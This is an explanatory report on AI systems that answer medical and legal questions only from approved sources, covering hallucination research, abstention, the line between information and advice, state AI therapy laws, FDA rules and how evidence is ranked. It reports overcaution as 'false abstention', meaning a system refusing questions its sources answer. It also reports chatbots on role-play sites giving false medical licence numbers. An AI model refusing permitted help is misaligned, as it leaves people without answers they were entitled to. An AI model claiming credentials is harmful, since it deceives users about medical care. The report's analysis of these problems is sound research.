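# Source-restricted answering and abstention in AI systems that give medical and legal advice

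## Why an AI system might answer only from approved sources

Source-restricted answering is a policy that lets an AI system state only what a chosen set of approved sources supports. In medicine, those sources might be drug leaflets and clinical guidelines; in law, they might be statutes, court decisions and official guidance. When the sources do not settle a question, the system abstains, or declines, which means that it gives no definite answer and instead says it does not know, refuses, or refers the user elsewhere. Some commercial products, called *curated tools* here, come close to this design. OpenEvidence answers doctors' questions from medical literature, and Lexis+ AI answers lawyers' questions from a legal publisher's collection. *General-purpose models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, serve all uses and are not tied to a professional collection.

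An AI system might answer only from approved sources because a wrong dose or a wrong deadline can do real damage, and a reader can check an answer based on a named document. But the policy leaves some people without an answer they needed.

### Who asks

Most people who ask AI systems medical questions are patients and other lay users. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health in July 2026. In January the figure was 200 million, a quarter of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says 40 million people use ChatGPT for healthcare every day*. These counts cover a broad range of health questions. Users also ask ChatGPT to explain medical bills and help appeal insurance denials, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026).

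KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In KFF's March poll, 19% of those who used AI for health named the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for doing so, and 18% named not having a regular provider.

Legal use is less well documented. The law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people in Britain around the turn of 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 16.3% had used a chatbot for help with it, according to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. They used chatbots for problems including evictions, deposits and rent disputes. Only 6% of them relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared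 with 1.9 for other people in a dispute, but were less likely to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% compared with 44.6%).

Professionals have taken up AI faster. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians in its 2026 survey said they use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. Much of that use is for paperwork. Fierce Healthcare's *Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* reports that 39% use AI to summarise research and standards of care, which is closer to asking it a medical question. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) cites OpenEvidence's own estimate that 40% of physicians use its tool. Some physicians use both specialist and general tools. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher in Boston, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases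 to a general model.

The closest figure for lawyers comes from a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by 8am, a software vendor, in autumn 2025. The share who used general-purpose AI tools for work had more than doubled from 27% a year earlier, according to LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026).

### How a fluent answer can be false

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text that ends at some cutoff date, then goes through further training that steers it towards helpful replies. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* concludes that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not look up verified facts. The same process produces true and false sentences in the same assured tone.

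Language models make factual errors partly because their training text contains errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models would make such errors even if the text were error-free. A model learns patterns that recur, such as grammar, spelling and the capitals of countries, but fails on facts that follow no pattern and appear only once. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, a model should know the famous drug interactions but be less reliable on an unusual pair of drugs or the filing deadline of a county court.

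Later training reduces such errors, but the usual tests encourage guessing because they score "I don't know" as a failure. Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

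Current models recall many more facts than those two did. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall that includes health and law, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, 2026). Its net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, is 67, so it must answer about 12% of questions incorrectly.

Such errors are commonly called *hallucinations*. In this report, a hallucination is a statement that is false or that the cited source does not support. Researchers define the word in different ways. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, and notes that others use the word for text with no grounding in the training data or the user's prompt. Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among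 all responses that were not correct. By that measure Fable 5.2 would score above 50%, although only about one in eight of its answers is wrong. A scoping review of November 2026, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, did not pool its sources' results, partly because their definitions of hallucination differed.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document collection, and the model composes its answer from them. The benefit is clearest when the facts have changed. For example, landlords in England have been unable to use the "no fault" eviction process called section 21 since 1 May 2026, according to the UK government's *Grounds for possession* (2026). A model whose training text ended in 2025 would have seen the old rule many times in that text and would state it with confidence. A system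 that fetches the current guidance can use the new rule in its answer. However, retrieval alone does not prevent the model from adding things from memory.

### Two questions that leave something out

People rarely ask questions in the form in which the sources answer them. Two examples will recur.

The first is "Can I take ibuprofen with my blood-pressure tablets?" The answer depends on which tablets. Healthify's *NSAIDs and blood pressure medicines*, a New Zealand guide for patients, says that two common types, ACE inhibitors (such as ramipril) and angiotensin receptor blockers, are each safe with a diuretic, or "water tablet", but that adding ibuprofen to either pair can damage the kidneys. Patient.info's *Can I take Ramipril and Ibuprofen together?* warns that even without a diuretic, taking the two drugs together significantly raises the risk of sudden kidney failure, and that a diuretic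 raises it further. Patient.info's page on amlodipine, a calcium channel blocker, says a few days of ibuprofen is generally safe. Healthify accepts that drugs of amlodipine's type may be less harmful in this combination, but its general advice to anyone on blood-pressure medicine is to avoid anti-inflammatories and to check with a doctor or pharmacist first. So even when a user names the tablet, the answer may depend on which approved source the system uses.

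The second question is "My landlord gave me 14 days' notice. Must I leave?" The answer depends on the place and the kind of tenancy. According to the UK government's *Giving notice to evict tenants*, for most private tenants in England, a landlord who has no complaint against the tenant must usually give four months' notice, and one who is owed rent must give four weeks'. The law firm Michelmores' *Grounds for Possession* (2026) lists certain grounds on which two weeks is enough, including damage to the property and breaches of the tenancy other than unpaid rent. Even a valid notice does not oblige the tenant to leave by the last day. If the tenant stays, the landlord has to apply to a court.

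In New York, a 14-day notice may be a demand for rent rather than a notice to leave. A landlord must serve this demand at least 14 days before filing a case for unpaid rent, according to the New York State Courts' *Before Starting a Case*. A lodger in England, who rents a room in the landlord's own home, has little protection from eviction. According to Shelter's *Lodgers*, a lodger on a rolling contract should get "reasonable notice", and the landlord can evict them without a court order once that notice ends.

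### Two separate rules

The policy joins two rules that are easy to run together:

1. Say only what the approved sources support.
2. Where the sources do not settle the question, decline.

A system that answers only from approved sources can still mislead users. Suppose it always returns the best-matching sentence from its collection. Asked about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets, it might reply that most adults can use ibuprofen. That sentence is true and comes from the NHS page *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, but the same page also says that some medicines do not mix well with ibuprofen and that anyone unsure should ask a pharmacist or doctor. A user on ramipril and a diuretic who saw only the first sentence would be dangerously misled about whether ibuprofen was safe for them.

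An AI system can also decline to answer without being restricted to approved sources. GPT-5-mini, for example, declines many SimpleQA questions. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple method with the same effect, in which the model answers a question twice, compares the answers, and declines if they disagree.

GPT-5-mini declines to answer when it is uncertain, whereas a source-restricted system declines when its approved documents don't contain the answer. Often only one of these conditions holds. A model trained on England's old housing law may give consistent, confident answers that are out of date. If no approved document contains a fact, a source-restricted system has to withhold it, even if any model could state it.

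### Four outcomes, and the ground between them

A system either answers or declines, and either choice can be right or wrong.

| Outcome | Ibuprofen | 14 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| Answered rightly | The user names ramipril and a diuretic. The system says not to add ibuprofen, because of the kidneys. | The user is a private tenant in England. The system says that the landlord must go to court if the tenant stays. |
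| Answered wrongly | Same tablets. The system says that a few days of ibuprofen are fine. | Same tenant. The system says to be out by day 14. |
| Declined rightly | The user names a tablet that no approved source covers. | The user lives in a country whose housing law is not in the collection. |
| Declined wrongly | The user names ramipril, the collection covers it, and the system says only "ask your doctor". | The collection holds the English guidance, and the system says that it cannot discuss legal matters. |

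The last row shows *false abstention*, which is declining a question that the system could have answered correctly from its sources. This is judged against the system's own collection. If the collection leaves out a tenant's country, the tenant gets no answer and the policy counts that as a success, even if a general-purpose model would have answered correctly. That loss shows up only in *corpus coverage*, the share of users' questions that the approved sources can answer.

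An answer is *grounded* if the cited source supports it, but a grounded answer can still be false. For example, a system that faithfully cites a 2025 guide to section 21 evictions gives a grounded answer that is wrong because the law has since changed.

OpenAI's published guidance for its models, as Kalai and colleagues report it, ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. The ranking does not specify how much better each outcome is than the next, or distinguish between the two kinds of declining.

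Most useful replies to the two running questions fall between a full answer and a refusal. For example, a system can ask a *clarifying question*, as pharmacists routinely do. In *Evelyn collects her prescription*, a training exercise from the Scottish health charity CHSS, a patient asks for the strongest ibuprofen in the shop, and the pharmacist asks what else she takes. "Just the tablets for my blood pressure," she says. She takes amlodipine and ramipril but doesn't name them, so a system given only that answer would have to ask again. OpenAI says that it trains its models to ask for missing context in health conversations. Users can also invite such questions. In Harvard Health's *AI in healthcare*, Rodman suggests asking the chatbot to interview you as a doctor would.

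A *partial answer* states what holds across the possible cases and marks what does not. For the landlord question, it could say that a private tenant in England does not have to leave just because the notice has run out, but a lodger may have to. *General information*, such as what an ACE inhibitor is, explains the subject without applying it to the user. Rodman is comfortable with patients asking chatbots for general information, but tells them never to ask "Should I take this medication?" He sorts questions by type, whereas a source-restricted system sorts them by whether a source settles the matter, as one does for taking ramipril with a diuretic.

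A *referral* sends the user to someone else. On its own, it is a form of declining to answer. It is more useful when it names a service the user can reach, as the English eviction guidance does by pointing tenants to free advice from the Housing Loss Prevention Advice Service.

Tests have trouble scoring responses that fall short of a full answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring gives a model no credit for asking for clarification or leaving out a doubtful detail. Artificial Analysis puts partial answers in their own category, but still counts them among the responses that were not correct.

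## Information, advice and the rules on who may give it

Many refusal policies distinguish between information and advice. *Information* applies to everyone, or to everyone in a described group. *Advice* applies knowledge to one person's facts to assess their situation or recommend what they should do. Court clerks in the United States apply this distinction daily. They can explain what a form is for and when it is due, but cannot tell a tenant whether to file it. AI systems that use the same distinction give the general rule and leave advice about a person's own case to a doctor or lawyer.

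### The distinction applied to the two questions

Information states a general fact or rule, while advice applies it to a particular person. It is information that ibuprofen can damage the kidneys of people who take an ACE inhibitor with a diuretic. Telling a patient not to take ibuprofen because they are on ramipril and a water tablet is advice. Similarly, a landlord in England needs a court order to remove a private tenant who stays after the notice ends. Stating that rule gives information, but telling a particular tenant that they can stay past day 14 is advice.

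The distinction between information and advice blurs once users have stated their facts. Suppose a user writes that she takes a diuretic and the ACE inhibitor ramipril. If the system replies with only a general statement about people who take both drugs, she can easily apply it to herself, so the reply works as advice even though it doesn't mention her. Users can also get round a refusal by asking a general question. A tenant whose chatbot won't discuss her notice can ask what the rules are for private tenants in England and apply them to her own case.

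In other cases the general rule does not settle the question, and someone has to weigh the facts. Whether someone in England is a lodger or a tenant, for example, can depend on how much of the home the landlord really lives in and shares, whatever the agreement calls them. Treating a patient with weak kidneys and severe pain also takes judgement when milder painkillers have failed. Easy and hard cases both count as advice, but the hard ones take more judgement to get from the source to a conclusion. A source-restricted system can answer the woman on ramipril because its source settles her question, but it should not use a guide that states only the general test to decide whether someone is a lodger.

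The distinction between information and advice is also hard to maintain when a system asks clarifying questions. Asking "Which tablets do you take?" collects facts about one person, which is the first step in giving advice. A system that gives only information never asks such questions, so it must give every user the same answer. If a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with their other medicines, the system can only list drug combinations for the user to sort through or tell them to see a pharmacist.

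### Unauthorised practice and professional duties

The distinction matters in law because many places reserve some kinds of help for licensed people, and giving that help without a licence is called *unauthorised practice*. California, for example, prohibits anyone without a licence from practising medicine or advertising that they do, and has similar rules for psychologists, counsellors and family therapists, according to *SB 903* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI in therapy. Practising medicine generally includes diagnosing and treating people.

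A dispute over a book helped set the boundary between legal information and legal advice. Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, sold a guide called *How to Avoid Probate!* with forms for readers to fill in. New York's lawyers tried to stop its sale as unauthorised practice, but in 1967 the state's highest court ruled for Dacey. The court reasoned that a book addresses the public at large, whereas a lawyer advises a particular person about a particular situation. A chatbot falls between the two because it serves the public at large but replies to one person's facts.

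In 1999 a federal court in Texas held that selling Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped users fill in legal documents, was the unauthorised practice of law. The Texas legislature responded by exempting software that carries a clear notice that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice.

The rules vary greatly from place to place. The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves only certain tasks in England and Wales, such as conducting litigation and speaking for someone in court, so anyone may tell an English tenant whether her notice is valid. In New York, a non-lawyer who gives a tenant that kind of help risks prosecution. A worldwide rule that chatbots must never give legal advice would therefore stop them from giving help in England that anyone else could lawfully give.

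Advice also creates duties. A professional who advises someone owes that person reasonable care, and usually confidentiality, and can be sued or lose their licence for falling short. One conversation can create these duties, though a general leaflet on the same subject would not. In *Togstad v. Vesely*, a Minnesota case decided in 1980, a woman asked a lawyer whether she could sue over her husband's medical treatment. He said he didn't think she had a case and did not mention the deadline for suing. She let the matter drop, and the deadline passed. The couple won about $650,000 from the lawyer's firm, although she had never formally hired him.

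### State laws on AI therapy

US states have acted first on mental health. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The rules it counts as bans are quite different, as the table shows. The terms and dates in the table come mainly from *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) and *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026). Utah, in the last row, has no ban.

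| State | In force | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI system may pose as a therapist or doctor, or be programmed to provide professional mental health care |
| Illinois | August 2025 | No therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it |
| Vermont | June 2026 | No mental health services through AI unless a professional provides them or they are part of an approved study |
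| Tennessee | July 2026 | No advertising or presenting AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Maine | July 2026 | No therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it |
| Colorado | August 2026 | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on how therapists use AI |
| Rhode Island | January 2027 | No therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it, and no treatment plans made by AI alone |
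| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots allowed if they disclose that they are AI |

Moen lists Rhode Island's law as in force since June 2026, but both Becker's Behavioral Health and Digital Health Insights give its effective date as January 2027.

These laws treat an AI system much as they would an unlicensed person. The stated purpose of the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* is to protect consumers from unqualified providers, including "unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Fines reach $10,000 per violation in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. Illinois also bars licensed therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or detect a client's emotions. Vermont is less restrictive, allowing professionals to use AI tools that meet federal health privacy rules if they review and approve the services first, according to Digital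 Health Insights.

Utah took the opposite approach, according to Quartz (2026). Its law requires a mental health chatbot to disclose that it is not human before use, again after the user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell what users type. Moen adds that a company that files a safety policy with the state gains a legal defence.

None of these rules depends on whether a statement comes from a good source. A chatbot that delivers therapy could break the Illinois law even if it quotes a clinical guideline word for word. Tennessee's law could allow a chatbot that makes things up, as long as nobody presents it as a professional. The bans therefore push developers towards refusing to answer or describing their products differently. The chatbot company Earkick changed its description. It at first avoided calling its chatbot a therapist, then adopted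 the word because users wrote it in reviews and it helped people find the app. After the bans, it dropped therapy and medical terms again, Newsday reported. It did not limit access in Illinois, and its representative called the Illinois law "very muddy".

### California's SB 903

California nearly joined the states with bans. SB 903, introduced by Senator Steve Padilla, passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Padilla argued that AI can be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself", in the words of a press release from his office.

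As it stood in June, the bill would have barred anyone from advertising therapy through a companion chatbot. Therapy providers could not have let AI make treatment recommendations without a professional's approval, or judge how urgently someone needed help. The bill tried to write the distinction between information and advice into law by exempting self-help and educational material that did not purport to offer therapy. It also exempted tools that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared.

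Under the final bill, AI could have scored a mental health questionnaire, but a professional would have had to interpret the result. Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that its restrictions were too broad, and his example was a case near that boundary, the required approval of routine screening decisions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by the physician Azra Bihorac. Interpreting a score above a published cutoff is much like the ramipril case, because applying the general rule takes little judgment once the facts are known.

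Newsom signed AB 1979, which bars AI from independently performing tasks reserved for licensed clinicians and requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect clinicians' judgement, but he vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians who override an AI recommendation. Bihorac points out that clinicians keep the right to disagree with a system their hospital bought but gain no new protection for doing so.

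### Chatbots that claim a licence

It is easier to prohibit false claims to be a professional than to prohibit advice, because a ban on false claims doesn't require anyone to distinguish advice from information. California bars AI products from implying that a licensed health professional is providing the care or advice. Twelve states have passed laws on *companion chatbots*, which are built for ongoing, human-like conversation. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies prohibitions on misrepresenting licensed professional services as a common theme. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were in effect by September 2026, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

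Pennsylvania sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026. A state task force had been looking since February for chatbots that posed as licensed professionals, and a false Pennsylvania medical licence number supplied by a chatbot is central to the state's case. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) describes tests by the news outlet Spotlight PA, in which a reporter picked or created doctor characters, described made-up symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. In the tests, characters on five other sites, including Replika and Talkie, also gave false licence numbers when prompted.

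The wrong in the Pennsylvania case is the chatbot's false claim to a credential, which would mislead a user even if all its medical statements were correct. Cases like this don't show that a chatbot should withhold medical information. Source-restricted answering would prevent the false claim, since no approved source could support it, but so would a ban on posing as a doctor.

A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, would go much further by making a chatbot's operator liable for any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unauthorised practice if a person gave it. The bill covers law, medicine and various other licensed professions, and an operator could not avoid liability by telling users that they are talking to a machine. A developer facing that rule would have a strong reason to make its chatbot decline questions near the boundary of unauthorised practice,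 including ones that an official leaflet answers.

More such proposals are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year, and it tracks restrictions on professional services as a separate category. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) notes that consumers also use AI for tax, legal and financial help, all areas with licensed professionals.

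### Medical device rules and the basis of a recommendation

US medical device law comes closer to asking for approved sources. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some *clinical decision support*, meaning software that helps a professional decide about a patient's care. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

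1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records, peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. Besides studies and guidelines, the FDA accepts other information that has been independently checked for accuracy and reliability. To meet the fourth condition, the software should explain its logic in plain language and show which patient data it used and which were missing. Under the 2026 revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against software merely because it offers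 a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met.

A curated tool that cites a guideline beside each statement fits this design well, but the doctor must also be able to see how the guideline leads to the recommendation for the particular patient. The FDA's approach permits advice as long as a professional can check it.

That exemption does not cover tools for patients. Software that advises a doctor that her patient on ramipril and a diuretic should avoid ibuprofen may fall outside device regulation. If the same advice goes to the patient, the third condition is not met, and the maker needs another reason why the product is not a regulated device. The burden is heaviest for companies that admit to a medical purpose. Woebot, a therapy chatbot that gave only pre-scripted replies, served roughly 1.5 million people before its maker closed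 the consumer app in 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the closure to problems with FDA authorisation and competition from general models such as ChatGPT. People continued to discuss the same problems with general models, which were not restricted to scripted replies.

### What AI developers have written

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Many people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop answering health and legal questions. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health AI work, replied that the model's behaviour had not changed. The policy governs what customers do with the service, so it mainly affects customers such as a company that sells automated legal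 advice.

The Model Spec is OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. The first version, published in May 2024, tells the model to give users information on legal, medical and financial topics but not regulated advice. It also asks for short disclaimers that explain the model's limits and suggest consulting a professional where appropriate. This is the same as the clerk's rule, and it doesn't settle the ramipril case, because the information and the advice there have almost the same content.

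Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, calls for frank advice that fits the person's situation and is based on care rather than defensive caution. It says needless refusal has real downsides, and it criticises responses that cite unlikely harms or add too many caveats. Anthropic's usage policy is stricter for businesses. Under the version in force from September 2025, a company that uses Claude to give consumers legal or medical advice must have a qualified professional review the output first and disclose that it uses AI. Individuals who ask Claude directly get no such review.

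Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's general policy confines its model to approved sources. OpenAI's Model Spec limits the kind of help the model gives, and Anthropic's constitution mostly relies on the model's judgement about harm.

### Whether advice is the right place for the line

The first argument for having AI systems give information but not advice is accountability. Someone who loses a home because of a solicitor's mistake can complain to a regulator and claim on the solicitor's insurance, but someone who relied on a chatbot may have no recourse. The American Psychological Association made a related argument to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, saying that licensing exists to protect consumers, so the limits on unlicensed people should also apply to chatbots.

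A second argument is that a chatbot has fewer facts to work with than a pharmacist. A pharmacist can look up a patient's record and knows to ask about things the patient would not think to mention. A chatbot has only what the user typed, which may be no more than "just the tablets for my blood pressure".

That argument supports asking for the missing facts more than refusing. If the user then names ramipril and a diuretic, and the approved leaflet covers that pair, a pharmacist's extra knowledge would rarely change the answer. It could when the user might have left out a fact that is decisive under the leaflet, and the system should then ask about that too. The accountability argument is harder to answer. Lawmakers could hold developers liable for bad advice instead of banning it, but liability as broad as New York's bill proposes would also lead developers to refuse more questions.

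The main argument against the line between information and advice is that the people it keeps from getting advice often have no professional to go to. A doctor or lawyer can apply a general rule, but a tenant may already have the official guide and be unable to tell which paragraph applies to her. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites research in which nearly half of US adults with mental health needs report barriers to care such as cost and scarcity, so they often cannot follow the advice to "see a professional".

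The same conflict has reached the courts in a case that did not involve AI. New York provides a simple form for people sued by debt collectors, with boxes to tick for each defence. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to give people free advice on which boxes fitted their case. New York's rules on unauthorised practice forbid this because it applies the law to one person's facts. A federal judge allowed the programme in 2022 on free-speech grounds. In September 2025 an appeals court set that order aside and sent the case back for the judge to apply a test more favourable to the state.

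## Which sources count as authoritative

The rules on who may give advice don't specify which documents an AI system may answer from. A medical source is authoritative because of the evidence behind it and the experts who checked it, while a legal source is authoritative because of who issued it. A UK Supreme Court judgment binds the lower courts in England even if it is poorly reasoned, but a poorly run drug trial is weak evidence even if a famous journal published it.

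### How medicine ranks its sources

Studies of a treatment differ in how well they rule out other explanations for their results. A *case report* describes one patient or a handful. An *observational study* compares people who took a drug with people who did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways. A *randomised trial* removes most of those differences by assigning the drug at random. A *systematic review* collects all the studies on a question using a stated method and often pools their results. The traditional ranking follows this order, from weakest to strongest.

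Guidelines and drug labels build on these studies. For a guideline, a panel of experts weighs the evidence along with harms, costs and patients' preferences, and recommends what doctors should do. A drug's manufacturer writes its label, which covers doses, interactions and warnings, and a regulator such as the FDA approves it. A label is often the best source on whether two drugs interact, but it rarely compares a drug with others for the same condition.

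Many guideline panels and Cochrane, a non-profit network that produces systematic reviews, rate evidence by a method called GRADE. Reviewers give all the studies of one outcome a single rating of high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies were open to bias, had too few patients, disagreed with each other, or tested people unlike the patients in question. They also lower it if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished.

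*Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* reports that, of 13,440 bodies of evidence in Cochrane reviews, 14% were rated high quality and 54% low or very low. A curator who admitted only high-quality evidence would therefore exclude about 86% of this material, including some useful warnings. For example, the warning that taking ibuprofen with ramipril and a diuretic can cause kidney failure rests mainly on observational studies and pharmacology, because it would be hard to justify a trial that deliberately exposed patients to that risk.

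Some developers rank documents by type instead. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) sorts about 40,000 documents into three tiers. Current guidelines and regulators' safety documents come first, then peer-reviewed consensus statements, then textbooks and hospitals' standard procedures. According to the paper, nobody has validated this order as a grading system.

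OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade feature gives the evidence behind each answer a letter grade adapted from the GRADE framework, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. An A means the evidence comes from the best study designs achievable for that question, or from a current guideline with a strong recommendation. A D means there is little more than case reports or laboratory work. A model assigns the grades, so a doctor who relies on one is trusting a second AI judgement in addition to the answer itself.

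### How law ranks its sources

A court must follow *binding authority* and may follow *persuasive authority*. Statutes bind the courts of the jurisdiction that enacted them. Whether a court decision binds another court depends on rank and jurisdiction. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that a UK Supreme Court precedent can bind the High Court, but not the reverse. A ruling by New York's highest court binds a housing judge in Brooklyn but is at most persuasive to a judge in Manchester.

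Countries also differ in which court decisions are binding. Some treat appeal rulings as precedent, while in others only certain classes of decisions are binding, such as constitutional court rulings, according to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026).

In a binding judgment, only the reasoning needed to reach the result binds later courts. The judgment may also contain passing remarks, summaries of the losing side's argument and dissents. A system that retrieves single passages can therefore quote a Supreme Court judgment word for word and still present a rejected argument as the law.

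The UK government's guidance on eviction is far easier for a tenant to follow than the housing statutes, but courts apply the statutes. A collection of sources for lay users will therefore rely on official guidance that is not legally binding, and its curator has to trust that whoever wrote the guidance read the law correctly.

A rule can stop being good law in several ways:

- A legislature repeals or amends a statute, wholly or in part.
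- A later statute contradicts an earlier one without mentioning it, and the later one prevails.
- A temporary provision expires, unless the legislature extends it.
- A higher court reverses a decision on appeal, or overrules it in a later case.
- A court finds that an earlier decision ignored a binding precedent (lawyers call such a decision *per incuriam*) and declines to follow it.

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) tests models on seven such relations between legal texts, including corrections to a misprinted threshold. Overruled judgments are hard to filter out because their text stays the same, so a search engine that matches words finds them as easily as before. Models do not reliably notice that a judgment has been overruled. The models tested in *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) struggled with US Supreme Court cases even though the later opinions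 explicitly overruled the earlier ones. They did worse on older cases and relied on shortcuts, such as the fact that an earlier case cannot overrule a later one.

### Who chooses the documents

Japan's National Cancer Center, a public body, runs the Cancer Information Service, a website for patients, families and the public. It covers types of cancer, tests, treatments and living with the disease, mainly in Japanese. Anyone can read the material that a system restricted to the site would use. Japanese researchers have restricted a chatbot to the site to test whether this reduced hallucinations.

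What OpenEvidence can draw on depends partly on which publishers agreed terms, as well as on which sources are best. Its founder, Daniel Nadler, says it began with material the US government publishes freely, including that of the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a review by two Canadian library staff, Martyniuk and McNeil. It then signed licences with publishers. One covers everything in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and four sister publications from 1990 onwards, according to OpenEvidence (2025). Another covers the full text of 13 journals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. A deal with the publisher Wiley added Cochrane's systematic reviews.

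Outsiders have trouble inspecting OpenEvidence's sources and reports. Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian quoted on UBC Wiki, could not assess its sources because she could not get an account without a health professional's identification number. Martyniuk and McNeil asked it for an in-depth report on cervical screening twice, a month apart, and got 13 references the first time and 23 the second. UpToDate, an older reference work for doctors, names each article's authors and discloses their interests, which OpenEvidence cannot do because its reports have no authors.

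LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have less freedom to choose which sources count as authoritative, because legislatures and courts decide what the law is. Both companies collect statutes, regulations and judgments from many jurisdictions, and add commentary. Much of the value of these collections comes from the companies' editors, who summarize each legal point in a judgment and maintain a *citator*, an index that shows how later courts treated a decision and flags decisions that may no longer be good law. The LexisNexis citator is called Shepard's and the Westlaw one KeyCite.

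Citators also make mistakes. In a 2018 comparison by the law librarian Paul Hellyer, Shepard's missed or mislabelled about a third of the later decisions that had undercut an earlier one, and KeyCite about a quarter. An AI tool that relies on a citator's flags repeats its errors and can introduce others.

### The study of OpenEvidence's references

The largest check on OpenEvidence's citations is reassuring but narrow. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 150 standard prompts and examined all 4,979 citations returned, about 33 per prompt. They confirmed none as fabricated and found attribution errors in three abstracts. Most of the references were recent and came from high-impact journals.

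That result matters because early chatbots were notorious for inventing references. However, Lotan and colleagues tested whether the references exist, but not whether they support the tool's clinical claims, which this report calls groundedness. An answer can cite a real, recent paper from a leading journal and still misstate its findings.

Paije Wilson and four colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison examined that missing step. They asked OpenEvidence specific questions about drug treatment and found inaccuracies in how it summarised its sources, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from a Wisconsin health librarians' group. The notice gives no error rate.

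Peer reviewers check a journal article before it is published, but nobody reviews the paragraph a model writes from it. In *OpenEvidence*, Philip and Kurian (2026) recommend the tool of that name to doctors and students, but list the lack of peer review among its limitations.

### When approved sources disagree

Lawyers have rules for settling conflicts between sources. A higher court prevails over a lower one, a later statute over an earlier one, and a specific provision usually over a general one. When two courts of equal rank disagree, as US federal appeals courts often do, each ruling binds only its own region until the Supreme Court decides. A system can handle that conflict by asking where the user is.

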